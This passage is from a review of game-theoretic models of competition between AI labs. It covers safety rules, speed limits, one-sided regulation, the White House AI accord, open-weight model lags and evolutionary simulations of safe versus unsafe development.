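But this depends on the kind of race. Polborn, who also co-developed the AGI model, had earlier found that adding competitors beyond two can make developers less reckless. In that earlier model, every developer ends up with a product, the least cautious one determines the risk for all, and more powerful products win more of the prize. With many rivals, a small increase in power is less likely to change who wins, so developers gain less from taking risks. By Polborn's formula, a third competitor reduces the incentive to take risks only if the most reckless developer values winning less than it fears the catastrophe, and increases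 it if that developer values winning more.

### What one more month is worth

Gan numerically models a race between three labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. One lab wins a commercial prize worth $\Pi$, and each lab has a business worth $B$. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and all three businesses.

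Suppose a lab considers finishing one month later. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, which makes each later stage less dangerous, but it costs the lab money in two ways:

- Future income loses value at the discount rate $r$, which is 0.25 percent a month.
- The lab becomes less likely to win. With three level labs and Gan's baseline numbers, falling a month behind lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 percent of what it stands to gain.

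The lab therefore loses 2.75 percent by taking the extra month. Let $V$ be the reduction in cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole takeoff period, if all three labs take the extra month. If only one lab takes it, the hazard falls by a third as much, because the other two are as dangerous as before. The lab accepts the delay only if $V/3$ is at least 2.75 percent, so $V$ must be at least 8.25 percent.

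For $N$ labs, the condition is

$$V \geq Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With $N=3$, $\kappa=0.075$ and $\pi=0.5$, the hurdle for one more month of delay (the right-hand side) is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so none falls behind and the hazard drops by the whole of $V$. An extra month is then worthwhile for the labs as a group whenever $V$ is at least 0.25 percent, whereas the threshold in the race is 33 times as high.

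The two hurdles lead to very different outcomes. When labs race, their research share is 50 percent, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff cuts the research share to 0.06 percent, lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 5.8 percent.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, the calculation can't show how strongly real markets reward a head start. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month, and the common rule lowers the probability to 3.8 percent.

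A common rule on speed could also backfire. Slowing down prolongs the time spent with dangerous AI models, and in Gan's model this is worth it only because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. If safety researchers learned nothing during the delay, slowing down would increase the danger at every research share.

### How labs offset extra safety

Suppose a regulator makes every lab spend more of its compute on safety but does not limit research. Safety knowledge then grows faster, leaving less danger for a delay to prevent. $V$ falls below the racing hurdle, and labs speed up until $V$ reaches the hurdle again or they run out of compute.

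The table compares the risk if labs had kept their old pace with the risk after they sped up. The old-pace figures for the two safety shares come from applying Gan's formulas with research held at 50 percent of compute.

| Change for every lab | Research share | Risk at the old pace | Risk after labs speed up | Part of the gain lost | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (5% of compute on safety) | 50.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | – | 5.8% |
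| 10% of compute on safety | 58.9% | about 65% | 67.5% | about 25% | 5.0% |
| 25% of compute on safety | 75.0% | about 46% | 53.6% | about 26% | 4.1% |
| Safety research 1.25 times as productive | 61.3% | 63.0% | 66.1% | 26% | 4.9% |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 78.1% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 34% | 4.3% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 95.0% | 31.6% | 44.0% | 29% | 3.5% |

When labs have to raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, but it could have fallen to about 46 percent without the increase in research. Making safety research more productive similarly loses 26 to 34 percent of its benefit. These losses offset only part of the safety gains, so every change still lowers the risk.

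Gan stresses that the same safety share gives a risk of 4.1 percent under a common rule on speed, far below 53.6 percent. But under that rule, labs nearly stop capability research. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, and labs keep spending 5 percent on safety, the risk is 47 percent. A large safety requirement with no speed limit therefore does almost as well as a one-year slowdown with no extra safety work.

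The offset also depends on labs being willing to take compute from their customers. In the 25 percent case, research and safety use all the compute, leaving none for customers. Labs in the game accept this because their payoff doesn't include income from customers during the takeoff period. Real labs need that income to pay for chips, so they would probably speed up less.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms split their resources between speed and safety, with no customers to take compute from, so a rule that forces them to spend more on safety slows them down. A large enough safety requirement also slows labs in Gan's model. With four labs instead of three, the race is so intense that each puts 95 percent of its compute into research. A required safety share of 25 percent would cut that to 75 percent at most.

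Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), removes the rivals and has a regulator allocate the compute. Moving compute from customers to extra safety research, mostly early on, then cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent without changing when new capabilities arrive. The best rule Gan tested that also slows research gives a risk within one percentage point of that. Taking compute from customers therefore causes the offset only if labs are also free to choose their own speed.

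For a safety rule to make labs speed up, fear must also have been holding them back already. Like the model maker facing a weak rule, they can only withdraw caution they were exercising. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the danger appears in every competitor's payoff but cancels out when each decides when to deploy its technology, so even the risk of a huge catastrophe deters no one. If real labs behaved this way, making AI safer would give them no new reason to hurry, and a safety rule would keep its whole benefit.

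### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Gan applies the model to an agreement that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

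1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls as well.
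4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices". The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not create a common auditor or require a single testing method.

None of the four layers limits how much compute a lab uses for capability research. In Gan's model, the racing hurdle therefore stays at 8.3 percent a month and the accord does not slow the race. If the audits lead labs to do more safety work, or make that work more productive, the risk falls, but labs offset part of the gain, as in the table. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab could still choose its speed.

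The signatories could also use their meetings to agree on a speed limit. In the model, such a pledge would not hold without enforcement, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The pledge could also raise questions under competition law.

Gan may underestimate how much audits slow development. The accord commits companies to fixing the problems auditors find, which takes time and staff. If audit reports delayed the next model at every lab by a month, the delay would work like a small common rule on speed. However, the four layers do not forbid a company from training or releasing a model while a problem remains, so any delay depends on how strictly each board interprets its duties.

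### When safety progress favours restraint

In Gan's model, better safety research speeds up the race, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain.

In their game, two firms can change speed at any time, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady fraction $g$ of full speed. Only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold can a disaster happen, at any moment, and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does, but both gain if they advance together.

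Suppose both firms are level and exactly at the threshold. They can pace, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises, or race at full speed. Let $m$ be the rate at which profits grow when both race, $r$ the discount rate, and $\lambda$ the hazard above the threshold, which is constant in this simple case. As a multiple of current yearly profit, the two paths are worth

$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r-gm},\qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r-m+\lambda}.$$

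Suppose $r$ is 20 percent, $m$ is 10 percent and $\lambda$ is 4 percent a year. If safety advances at half of full speed ($g=0.5$), pacing is worth 6.7 and racing 7.1, so both firms prefer to race. At four-fifths of full speed ($g=0.8$), pacing is worth 8.3 and racing is still worth 7.1. In general, pacing is worth more than racing when $\lambda$ exceeds $(1-g)m$, which is easier to satisfy when $g$ is higher.

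Each firm also needs a reason not to pull ahead. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. A firm that pulls ahead therefore can't count on keeping its lead, and it risks disaster.

The firms may still race, depending on the level of hazard. When the hazard is low, they race. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so each firm may race because it expects the other to. Racing stops being an equilibrium only at high levels. Faster safety progress means that pacing can last over a wider range of hazards and racing over a narrower one. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough hazards even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

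The two models give different results mainly because safety progress affects a racing firm differently in each. In Gan's model, safety knowledge cuts the danger by the same proportion at any speed, and no level of capability is completely safe. Better safety research therefore also protects racing labs, which leaves them less to gain from waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progress mainly benefits firms that stay behind the threshold. In the example, faster safety progress raises the value of pacing from 6.7 to 8.3 but doesn't change the value of racing.

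Rivalry does not explain the difference. Even under Gan's common rule, labs raise their research share from 0.06 to 0.22 percent when safety research becomes 1.25 times as productive. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms also speed up when safety advances faster, because they keep pace with it. Careful developers speed up in both models, but reckless ones speed up only in Gan's.

Whether restraint can last without a regulator depends on other assumptions too. Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so no lab can slow down on condition that the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can respond at once. Safety in their model also improves without any effort from the firms, because the threshold rises at a fixed rate whatever they spend. A rule that makes labs devote more compute to safety fits their model only if the extra work makes the threshold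 rise faster.

Which account fits AI better may depend on the type of safety work. A containment system that reliably holds any model up to a known level of capability resembles a threshold, because a lab loses its protection once its models exceed that level. Training that makes every model somewhat less likely to misbehave is closer to Gan's safety knowledge. Labs do both kinds of work, so a rule could strengthen restraint in one area and produce an offset in another.

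Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide a new capability until it deploys it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, imperfect monitoring can lead to a war of attrition in which each firm would stop if the other did, but neither wants to stop first.

An audit could therefore encourage restraint without limiting speed, if labs learned from it how advanced their rivals' unreleased models were. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so labs may learn little about their rivals this way. Disclosure could also make matters worse if labs cannot respond by slowing down together, as in the 2016 model, where teams that knew more about their rivals took greater risks.

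## Rules that bind some competitors and not others

Gan's common rule slows every lab at once, but most real rules leave some developers out. A national law may not reach a foreign lab. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a comparison between a quantity, such as training compute, and a set value. A rule with a threshold exempts the firms below it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If customers or technical leadership shift to an unregulated developer, the regulated firms could become safer while AI as a whole becomes more dangerous.

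### The argument against one-sided rules

Opponents of one-sided rules believe that somebody will build the most capable AI whatever a single country or company does. Safety work takes money and time, so a developer that has to do more of it falls behind one that doesn't. Customers switch to the cheaper or more capable product, and a less careful firm takes the lead. A government that regulates only its own developers then loses influence over the technology without making it safer.

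Gan describes an objection from inside the industry that a lab that slows its capability research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this way of thinking, quotes Google's claim that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global AI competition. Google also complained that policymakers had focused on the risks of AI and often ignored the harm misguided regulation does to innovation and national competitiveness.

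Firms might also move abroad. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) points out that if AI and robots do most of the work in an industry, production could become much more mobile. Taxing or regulating AI in one country could drive production to countries with laxer policies, as already happens with some taxes. The paper treats this future as far from certain. A rule on what firms sell in a country is also harder to escape than a rule on what they develop there. DCB0129 covers every notes product for NHS use, so a supplier can't avoid it by moving abroad.

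### When average safety falls

Suppose two firms sell similar products. The careful firm's product has a safety level of 50 and its rival's has 30. A new rule binds only the careful firm and raises its level to 60, but the extra cost drives some of its customers to the rival. Each customer who stays gains 10 points of safety, and each one who leaves loses 20. Average safety across all customers therefore falls if more than a third of the careful firm's customers leave. If that firm started with 80 percent of the market, this would happen once its share dropped below about 53 percent.

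More generally, let $g$ be the regulated firm's improvement and $d$ its lead in safety before the rule. Average safety falls if the fraction of its customers who leave exceeds

$$\frac{g}{g+d}.$$

| Regulated firm's lead before the rule | Customers who must leave, 2-point improvement | Customers who must leave, 10-point improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 17% | 50% |
| 20 | 9% | 33% |
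| 40 | 5% | 20% |

As the first row shows, if both firms were equally safe to begin with, average safety can't fall even if every customer leaves the regulated firm. A one-sided rule can backfire only if the regulated firm was already the safer one, or if the unregulated firm responds by cutting its own safety.

Small improvements look fragile in the table, but they also cost less, so they should drive away fewer customers. Suppose the careful firm, with its 20-point lead, loses 4 percent of its customers for each point of safety that the law adds. A rule that adds 2.5 points raises average safety among its original customers from 50 to 50.25. Adding 5 points leaves the average at 50, and adding 10 lowers it to 48. Strict rules are the harmful ones here, unlike in the supply-chain game of Laufer and colleagues.

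The same formula applies to a race in which only the winner's safety matters, as in the 2016 model by Armstrong and his co-authors. Suppose two labs are equally likely to win, and the careful lab's AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe while the other's carries 40 percent, so the overall risk is 30 percent. A rule then cuts the careful lab's risk to 10 percent but slows that lab down. The overall risk rises if the careful lab loses more than a third of its chance of winning, falling from 50 percent to below 33 percent. In Gan's baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. At that rate, the careful lab could fall about nine months behind before the rule raised the overall risk.

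### When one lab slows down alone

Gan's own calculation concerns three identical labs, each with a research share of 50 percent. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best for the three labs together, its rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule at the same level would achieve. Milder restraint by one lab achieves about the same fraction of the reduction. If one lab cuts its share to 10 percent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three cut to 10 percent.

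Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would be about 61 percent under Gan's formulas, so the rivals' response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

The industry is right that a restrained lab loses its lead. By the same formulas, its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles, while the restrained lab's falls by about a fifth, even though all the labs are more likely to survive.

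But a lab can lose its lead without making AI more dangerous. Even if both rivals responded by putting 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows, the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 68 percent. In that extreme case, one lab's restraint would raise the risk only if the lab had been unusually careful beforehand, causing less than about 18 percent of the total danger instead of a third.

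Whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on the size of the prize $\Pi$ relative to $B$, the business that each lab keeps even if it loses. For a lab with a chance $p$ of winning, arriving a month earlier raises its expected payoff, apart from discounting and danger, by the fraction

$$\kappa\,\frac{\Pi p(1-p)}{B+\Pi p}.$$

When one lab slows down, each rival's $p$ rises, which affects this fraction in two ways. The numerator grows as $p$ approaches one half, because a month's lead shifts the odds most when the contest is even. The denominator grows too, because a lab that is more likely to win has more to lose in a catastrophe. Starting from a race between $N$ equal labs, where $p=1/N$, the fraction rises with $p$ if

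$$B\left(1-\frac{2}{N}\right)>\frac{\Pi}{N^2},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac{\Pi}{B}<N(N-2).$$

Rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by speeding up if the prize is below a certain threshold, and by slowing down if it is above it. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs the threshold is three times what each lab's business is worth, and with four labs it is eight times.

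Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times $B$, which is the boundary case where a tiny amount of restraint has no effect on the rivals. A large amount still slows them, because each rival's gain from a month's lead falls from 2.5 to about 2.3 percent as its chance of winning rises from a third to almost a half. If the prize were worth only half of $B$, the gain would instead rise by about 5 percent, and the rivals would speed up.

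Covering a second lab makes a much bigger difference than covering the first. If a rule holds two labs to 0.06 percent and leaves the third free, Gan's formulas put the free lab's best research share at about 4 percent and the risk at about 17 percent. That achieves more than four-fifths of the benefit of a rule covering all three. With no close rival left, the free lab would gain little from extra speed and would risk losing a prize it is nearly certain to win. One foreign lab outside a domestic rule would therefore undo much less of the rule's benefit than two foreign labs racing each other.

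These results don't show whether a less safe developer would take the lead, because in Gan's model all labs are equally dangerous at a given pace and the public is equally well off whichever one wins. The model therefore leaves out the concern that one lab might take far less care than another or might misuse its lead.

### How strict demands on a leader help new firms enter

A rule that binds only some companies can also create new competitors. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer that each train an AI system on examples. Each company chooses what share of its examples to label with the safest answer rather than the most useful one. A larger share of safety examples reduces safety violations but worsens performance, because the safest answer and the most useful answer differ.

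Each company has to keep its violations below a limit to avoid damage to its reputation. The established company's limit is stricter, partly because regulation often demands more from firms that use a lot of compute and the public is more likely to notice a large firm's failures. All users choose whichever model performs best.

Suppose the established company has unlimited data and labels a share $s$ of it for safety. Its performance error is then $s^2L$, where $L$ measures how much the useful and safe answers disagree. More data can't remove this error, because it comes from the mix. A newcomer with no safety limit uses only performance examples, and its error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\nu}$ as its number of examples $n$ grows. Apart from constants, it catches up at

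$$n=\left(s^2L\right)^{-1/\nu}.$$

Jagadeesan and colleagues take $\nu=0.34$ from research on language models. With this value, a rule that makes the established company raise its safety share from 10 to 20 percent quadruples the company's error and cuts the data the newcomer needs by a factor of about 59. The newcomer can therefore overtake even a company with infinite data, unless safe answers are also the most useful.

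If the established company's data are limited, the advantage appears only once its dataset is large enough. After that, a tenfold increase in its data raises the newcomer's requirement by a factor of only about 5.6, and eventually the requirement stops growing.

Giving the newcomer a safety limit of its own makes entry harder because it narrows the gap between the best performance each company could reach under its own limit with unlimited data. Halving this gap multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, and by 15 or more when the limits are already close. A regulator who wants both safety and competition therefore faces a trade-off, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that entry by less careful firms "leads to a race to the bottom for safety".

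In their model, safety falls because users move to the newcomer, not because the established company relaxes its standards. Suppose the established company's product commits four violations per thousand answers without the rule and two with it, while the newcomer's commits six. If the newcomer overtakes only because of the rule, all users switch and the rate they experience rises from four to six, so the rule has backfired. If the established company's product would also have committed six without the rule, users experience the same rate either way, and the rule has failed to improve safety but has not backfired.

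The result is probably too extreme for real markets, where users want different things and would not all leave at once. Jagadeesan and colleagues also don't examine whether the newcomer survives in the long run. A newcomer that took most of the market would soon be a large company and would face the stricter limit, unless the law exempted it for some reason other than size.

### Rules that firms can choose to leave

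Some exemptions depend on what a firm does with its model, so a firm can change its behaviour to qualify. Qiu and colleagues study exemptions for open-source models, such as the one in the EU's AI Act. The regulator sets a threshold $\theta$ on a scale of openness from 0 to 1. A model maker whose openness $\omega$ is below the threshold pays a compliance cost $F$, and one at or above it pays nothing. Before this cost, its profit is

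$$U(\omega)=\big(\epsilon\omega+\delta(1-\omega)\big)\alpha_1-\alpha_0\omega-c\,\alpha_1(1-\omega).$$

The first term combines the model developer's reputational benefit from openness ($\epsilon$) with its revenue share ($\delta$), both of which depend on the finished product's performance $\alpha_1$. The second term is the cost of documenting and releasing a model with performance $\alpha_0$. The third is the cost of hosting the model, which users bear themselves if the model is open. The builder chooses $\alpha_1$, and greater openness lowers its cost of improving the model.

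If $\omega^*$ is the openness that the firm would choose without a rule, and the threshold is the best exempt option, the firm opens up to escape the rule when

$$F>U(\omega^*)-U(\theta).$$

With $\delta=0.7$, $\epsilon=c=0.1$, $\alpha_0=0.05$ and a threshold of 0.8, this gives:

| Compliance cost | Openness the firm chooses | Spending on compliance | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0 | 0.045 |
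| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.032 |

A more demanding rule leads the firm to spend more on compliance until the cost reaches about 0.013, above which the firm spends nothing. If the money would have paid for safety tests, doubling the cost from 0.01 to 0.02 ends the tests.

Qiu and colleagues don't include safety in their game, so it can't show whether the rule makes the product less safe. The firm does no more testing than it would have done without the rule, and its model is more open. Outsiders can examine an open model more easily, but they can also remove its safeguards. The makers of the most capable models have the least reason to avoid the rule by opening their models, because they can earn a lot from a closed model without a builder's improvements.

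Openness might also slow a race. In Gan's model, when labs immediately publish every capability finding, they slow to the pace of the common rule because none of them can get ahead. Releasing a model's weights some months later, while keeping the research private, leaves much of the incentive to race. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also see the published findings.

Firms can also avoid a rule that applies above a compute threshold by training models just below it. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns to scale will shrink the performance advantage of very large models over small ones. If so, firms would give up less and less performance by staying below a fixed threshold, and more of the capable models would fall outside the rule.

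### How close the unregulated rivals are

The effect of a one-sided rule depends on how good the alternatives are. Open-weight models give a rough indication of this, although some of their developers are subject to the same laws as closed labs. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

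Other estimates are mostly a little longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

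Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

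Price seems to matter less than these gaps. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, many people still pay for the most intelligent model, though open models offer huge savings once they can do a given task. Customers who accept a 45-fold difference in price to get abilities that the cheaper models don't have yet are unlikely to leave if safety work adds a few percent to the bill.

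A rule that delays closed models is therefore more likely to move customers to open models than one that only makes closed models more expensive. If open developers kept their pace, a 90-day delay would erase almost all of the 93-day lead on Raschka's measure, but about half of the lead in cybersecurity. The lead would shrink less if open developers learn from closed models and so slow down when closed developers do.

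Customers who moved would often get weaker protection. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open models, and a developer can't monitor or ban the users of a model that runs on someone else's computers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or biology tasks with dangerous uses that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. In the two-firm formula, this means a large $d$, so a rule could lower average safety even if it drove away relatively few customers.

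However, average safety is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because a criminal can pick the least protected model that is good enough, regardless of what everyone else uses. Safeguards on closed models protect the public from misuse of those models' newest abilities only until an open model catches up. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. If a rule delayed closed models by three months while open developers kept their pace, a gap of four to seven months would shrink to between one and four, unless defenders could use the closed models before their public release.

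## The case that penalties help in some races and do harm in others

Even a penalty that applies to every careless developer can do harm if the risks it discourages were worth taking. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *To regulate or not*, using evolutionary game theory. Firms in their model copy choices that have worked well for others, rather than calculating the best choice in advance.

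### The race

Two developers race to be the first to dominate some field of AI, which takes $W$ steps of work. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE means following safety procedures, which costs $c$ and moves the developer forward one step. Playing UNSAFE costs nothing extra and moves it forward $s$ steps, where the speed advantage $s$ is greater than 1. The two developers also split an income of $b$ each round in proportion to their speed. With the usual numbers ($b=4$, $c=1$, $s=1.5$), one round pays a developer:

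| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Plays SAFE | $b/2-c=1$ | $b/(s+1)-c=0.6$ |
| Plays UNSAFE | $sb/(s+1)=2.4$ | $b/2=2$ |

Whoever finishes first also wins a prize $R$, and developers that tie share it. (The original notation is $B$, which stands for a lab's existing business in Gan's model.)

The disaster risk $p_r$ is the probability that a developer always playing UNSAFE suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. A developer that plays UNSAFE half the time faces half that risk. In the basic model, the disaster harms nobody else.

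Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs. Each developer sometimes compares its earnings with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

### Three zones

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. With a prize of 10,000 and 100 steps, developers that stick to one choice earn on average, per round:

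| Disaster risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

Two safe developers each get half of the prize over 100 rounds, or 50 a round, plus 1 in income. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds, so the same half is worth 75 a round, but they may lose it all.

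If we ignore the small income from each round, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when

$$\frac{R}{2W}>(1-p_r)\frac{sR}{2W},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p_r>1-\frac1s.$$

This doesn't guarantee that safety spreads. In a large population, the strategy that tends to take over is the one that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer shares the prize with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one. Safety therefore spreads when

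$$\frac{R}{2W}>(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sR}{W}+\frac{sR}{2W}\right),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p_r>1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

For $s=1.5$, the boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78, which creates three zones:

- In the compliance zone, where the risk is above 0.78, safety is best for the developers as a group and spreads by itself.
- In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, safety is still best for the group, but unsafe developers win the prize so often that others copy them.
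- In the innovation zone, below 0.33, the developers earn more if they all play UNSAFE, and they do.

The dilemma zone grows with the number of competitors, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones. With five developers in each race, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* finds that the zone shrinks when some developers have far more connections and influence than others, and suggests that regulators could then concentrate on a few influential firms.

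In a very long race, developers can instead be more careful than is good for their combined earnings when the risk is between 25 and 50 percent. The prize hardly matters in such a race, so two safe developers earn about 1 a round and two unsafe ones earn $2(1-p_r)$. Unsafe development therefore earns the pair more at any risk below 50 percent. But developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move tend to displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25 percent.

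### What penalties do in each zone

Penalties that take away only a round's income don't work in a short race. The 2019 model includes a chance that unsafe work is discovered and the developer loses that round's income, but this chance doesn't appear in either boundary. An unsafe developer that loses a few rounds of income still comes out ahead if it wins the prize.

The later papers therefore study penalties that reduce speed. In one simulation by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, an institution cuts the speed of every unsafe developer by 0.5. With $s=1.5$, this removes the whole speed advantage. Unsafe developers then only tie with safe ones, and safety spreads at any risk above about 2 percent. If everyone adopts the strategy that spreads, the penalty has these effects:

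| Disaster risk | Choice without the penalty | Earnings per round | Choice with the penalty | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | UNSAFE | 61.6 | SAFE | 51 |
| 60% | UNSAFE | 30.8 | SAFE | 51 |
| 90% | SAFE | 51 | SAFE | 51 |

At a risk of 90 percent, the penalty changes nothing. At 60 percent, it makes developers safer and increases their earnings. At 20 percent, it also prevents disasters, but developers earn 17 percent less because they give up speed that was worth the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. It isn't backfiring in the strict sense, because safety rises while beneficial innovation, measured by developers' average earnings, falls.

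A penalty that is too small can also lower earnings without making anyone safer. Suppose the penalty cuts an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 1.2 when the risk is 60 percent. The unsafe developer still beats every safe rival to the prize, so UNSAFE still spreads. Everyone faces the same risk as before but takes longer to finish, and earnings fall from 30.8 to 24.8 a round.

Developers might also punish each other, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, assume that a safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of its own speed. If punishment brings both to a halt, safety spreads throughout the dilemma zone but not beyond it. Over-regulation occurs when punishment slows the punisher slightly and the rival severely,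 because safety can then spread even where the risk is low. For example, if the punisher's speed falls by 0.3 to 0.7 and the unsafe rival's falls by 1 to 0.5, the punisher wins the race.

The same paper finds that rewarding safe developers with extra speed, for example through shared knowledge or staff, can promote safety without over-regulation in several scenarios.

### Penalising only broken promises

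As a remedy, Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to promise to be safe, and penalising only those that break the promise. Before each race, two developers can agree to play SAFE. If either refuses, both may play UNSAFE without penalty.

This works because a developer willing to promise races when its rival refuses. At a risk of 60 percent, two developers that keep an agreement earn 51 each per round. If one of them meets a rival that refuses, both race and earn 30.8 each, the same as two refusers. Willing developers therefore do as well as refusers do against refusers, and better when they meet each other, so willingness spreads. At a risk of 20 percent, a pair that keeps an agreement still earns 51 each, but refusers earn 61.6, so developers refuse.

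Ignoring the small cost of making an agreement, developers join one when two safe firms earn more than two unsafe ones. The point where these earnings are equal is exactly the boundary between the dilemma zone and the innovation zone, and the regulator doesn't have to know where it lies. In the simulations, developers that refuse agreements dominate at low risk, and those that keep and enforce them dominate at intermediate risk. At high risk, most developers are safe without any agreement.

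Voluntary commitments need an effective penalty for cheating. At a risk of 60 percent, a developer that promises to be safe and then races would earn 61 a round against an honest partner if nobody punished it. In the simulations, some cheats survive when punishing them slows the punisher as much as the cheat. The White House accord is also a voluntary commitment, but it isn't binding, so it lacks the penalty that deters cheats in the scheme.

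### How people and language models play the game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race online for money. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs with the round payoffs shown in the first table. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after every round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but could lose everything with a probability that depended on how often they had played UNSAFE. For a player who always chose UNSAFE, this probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

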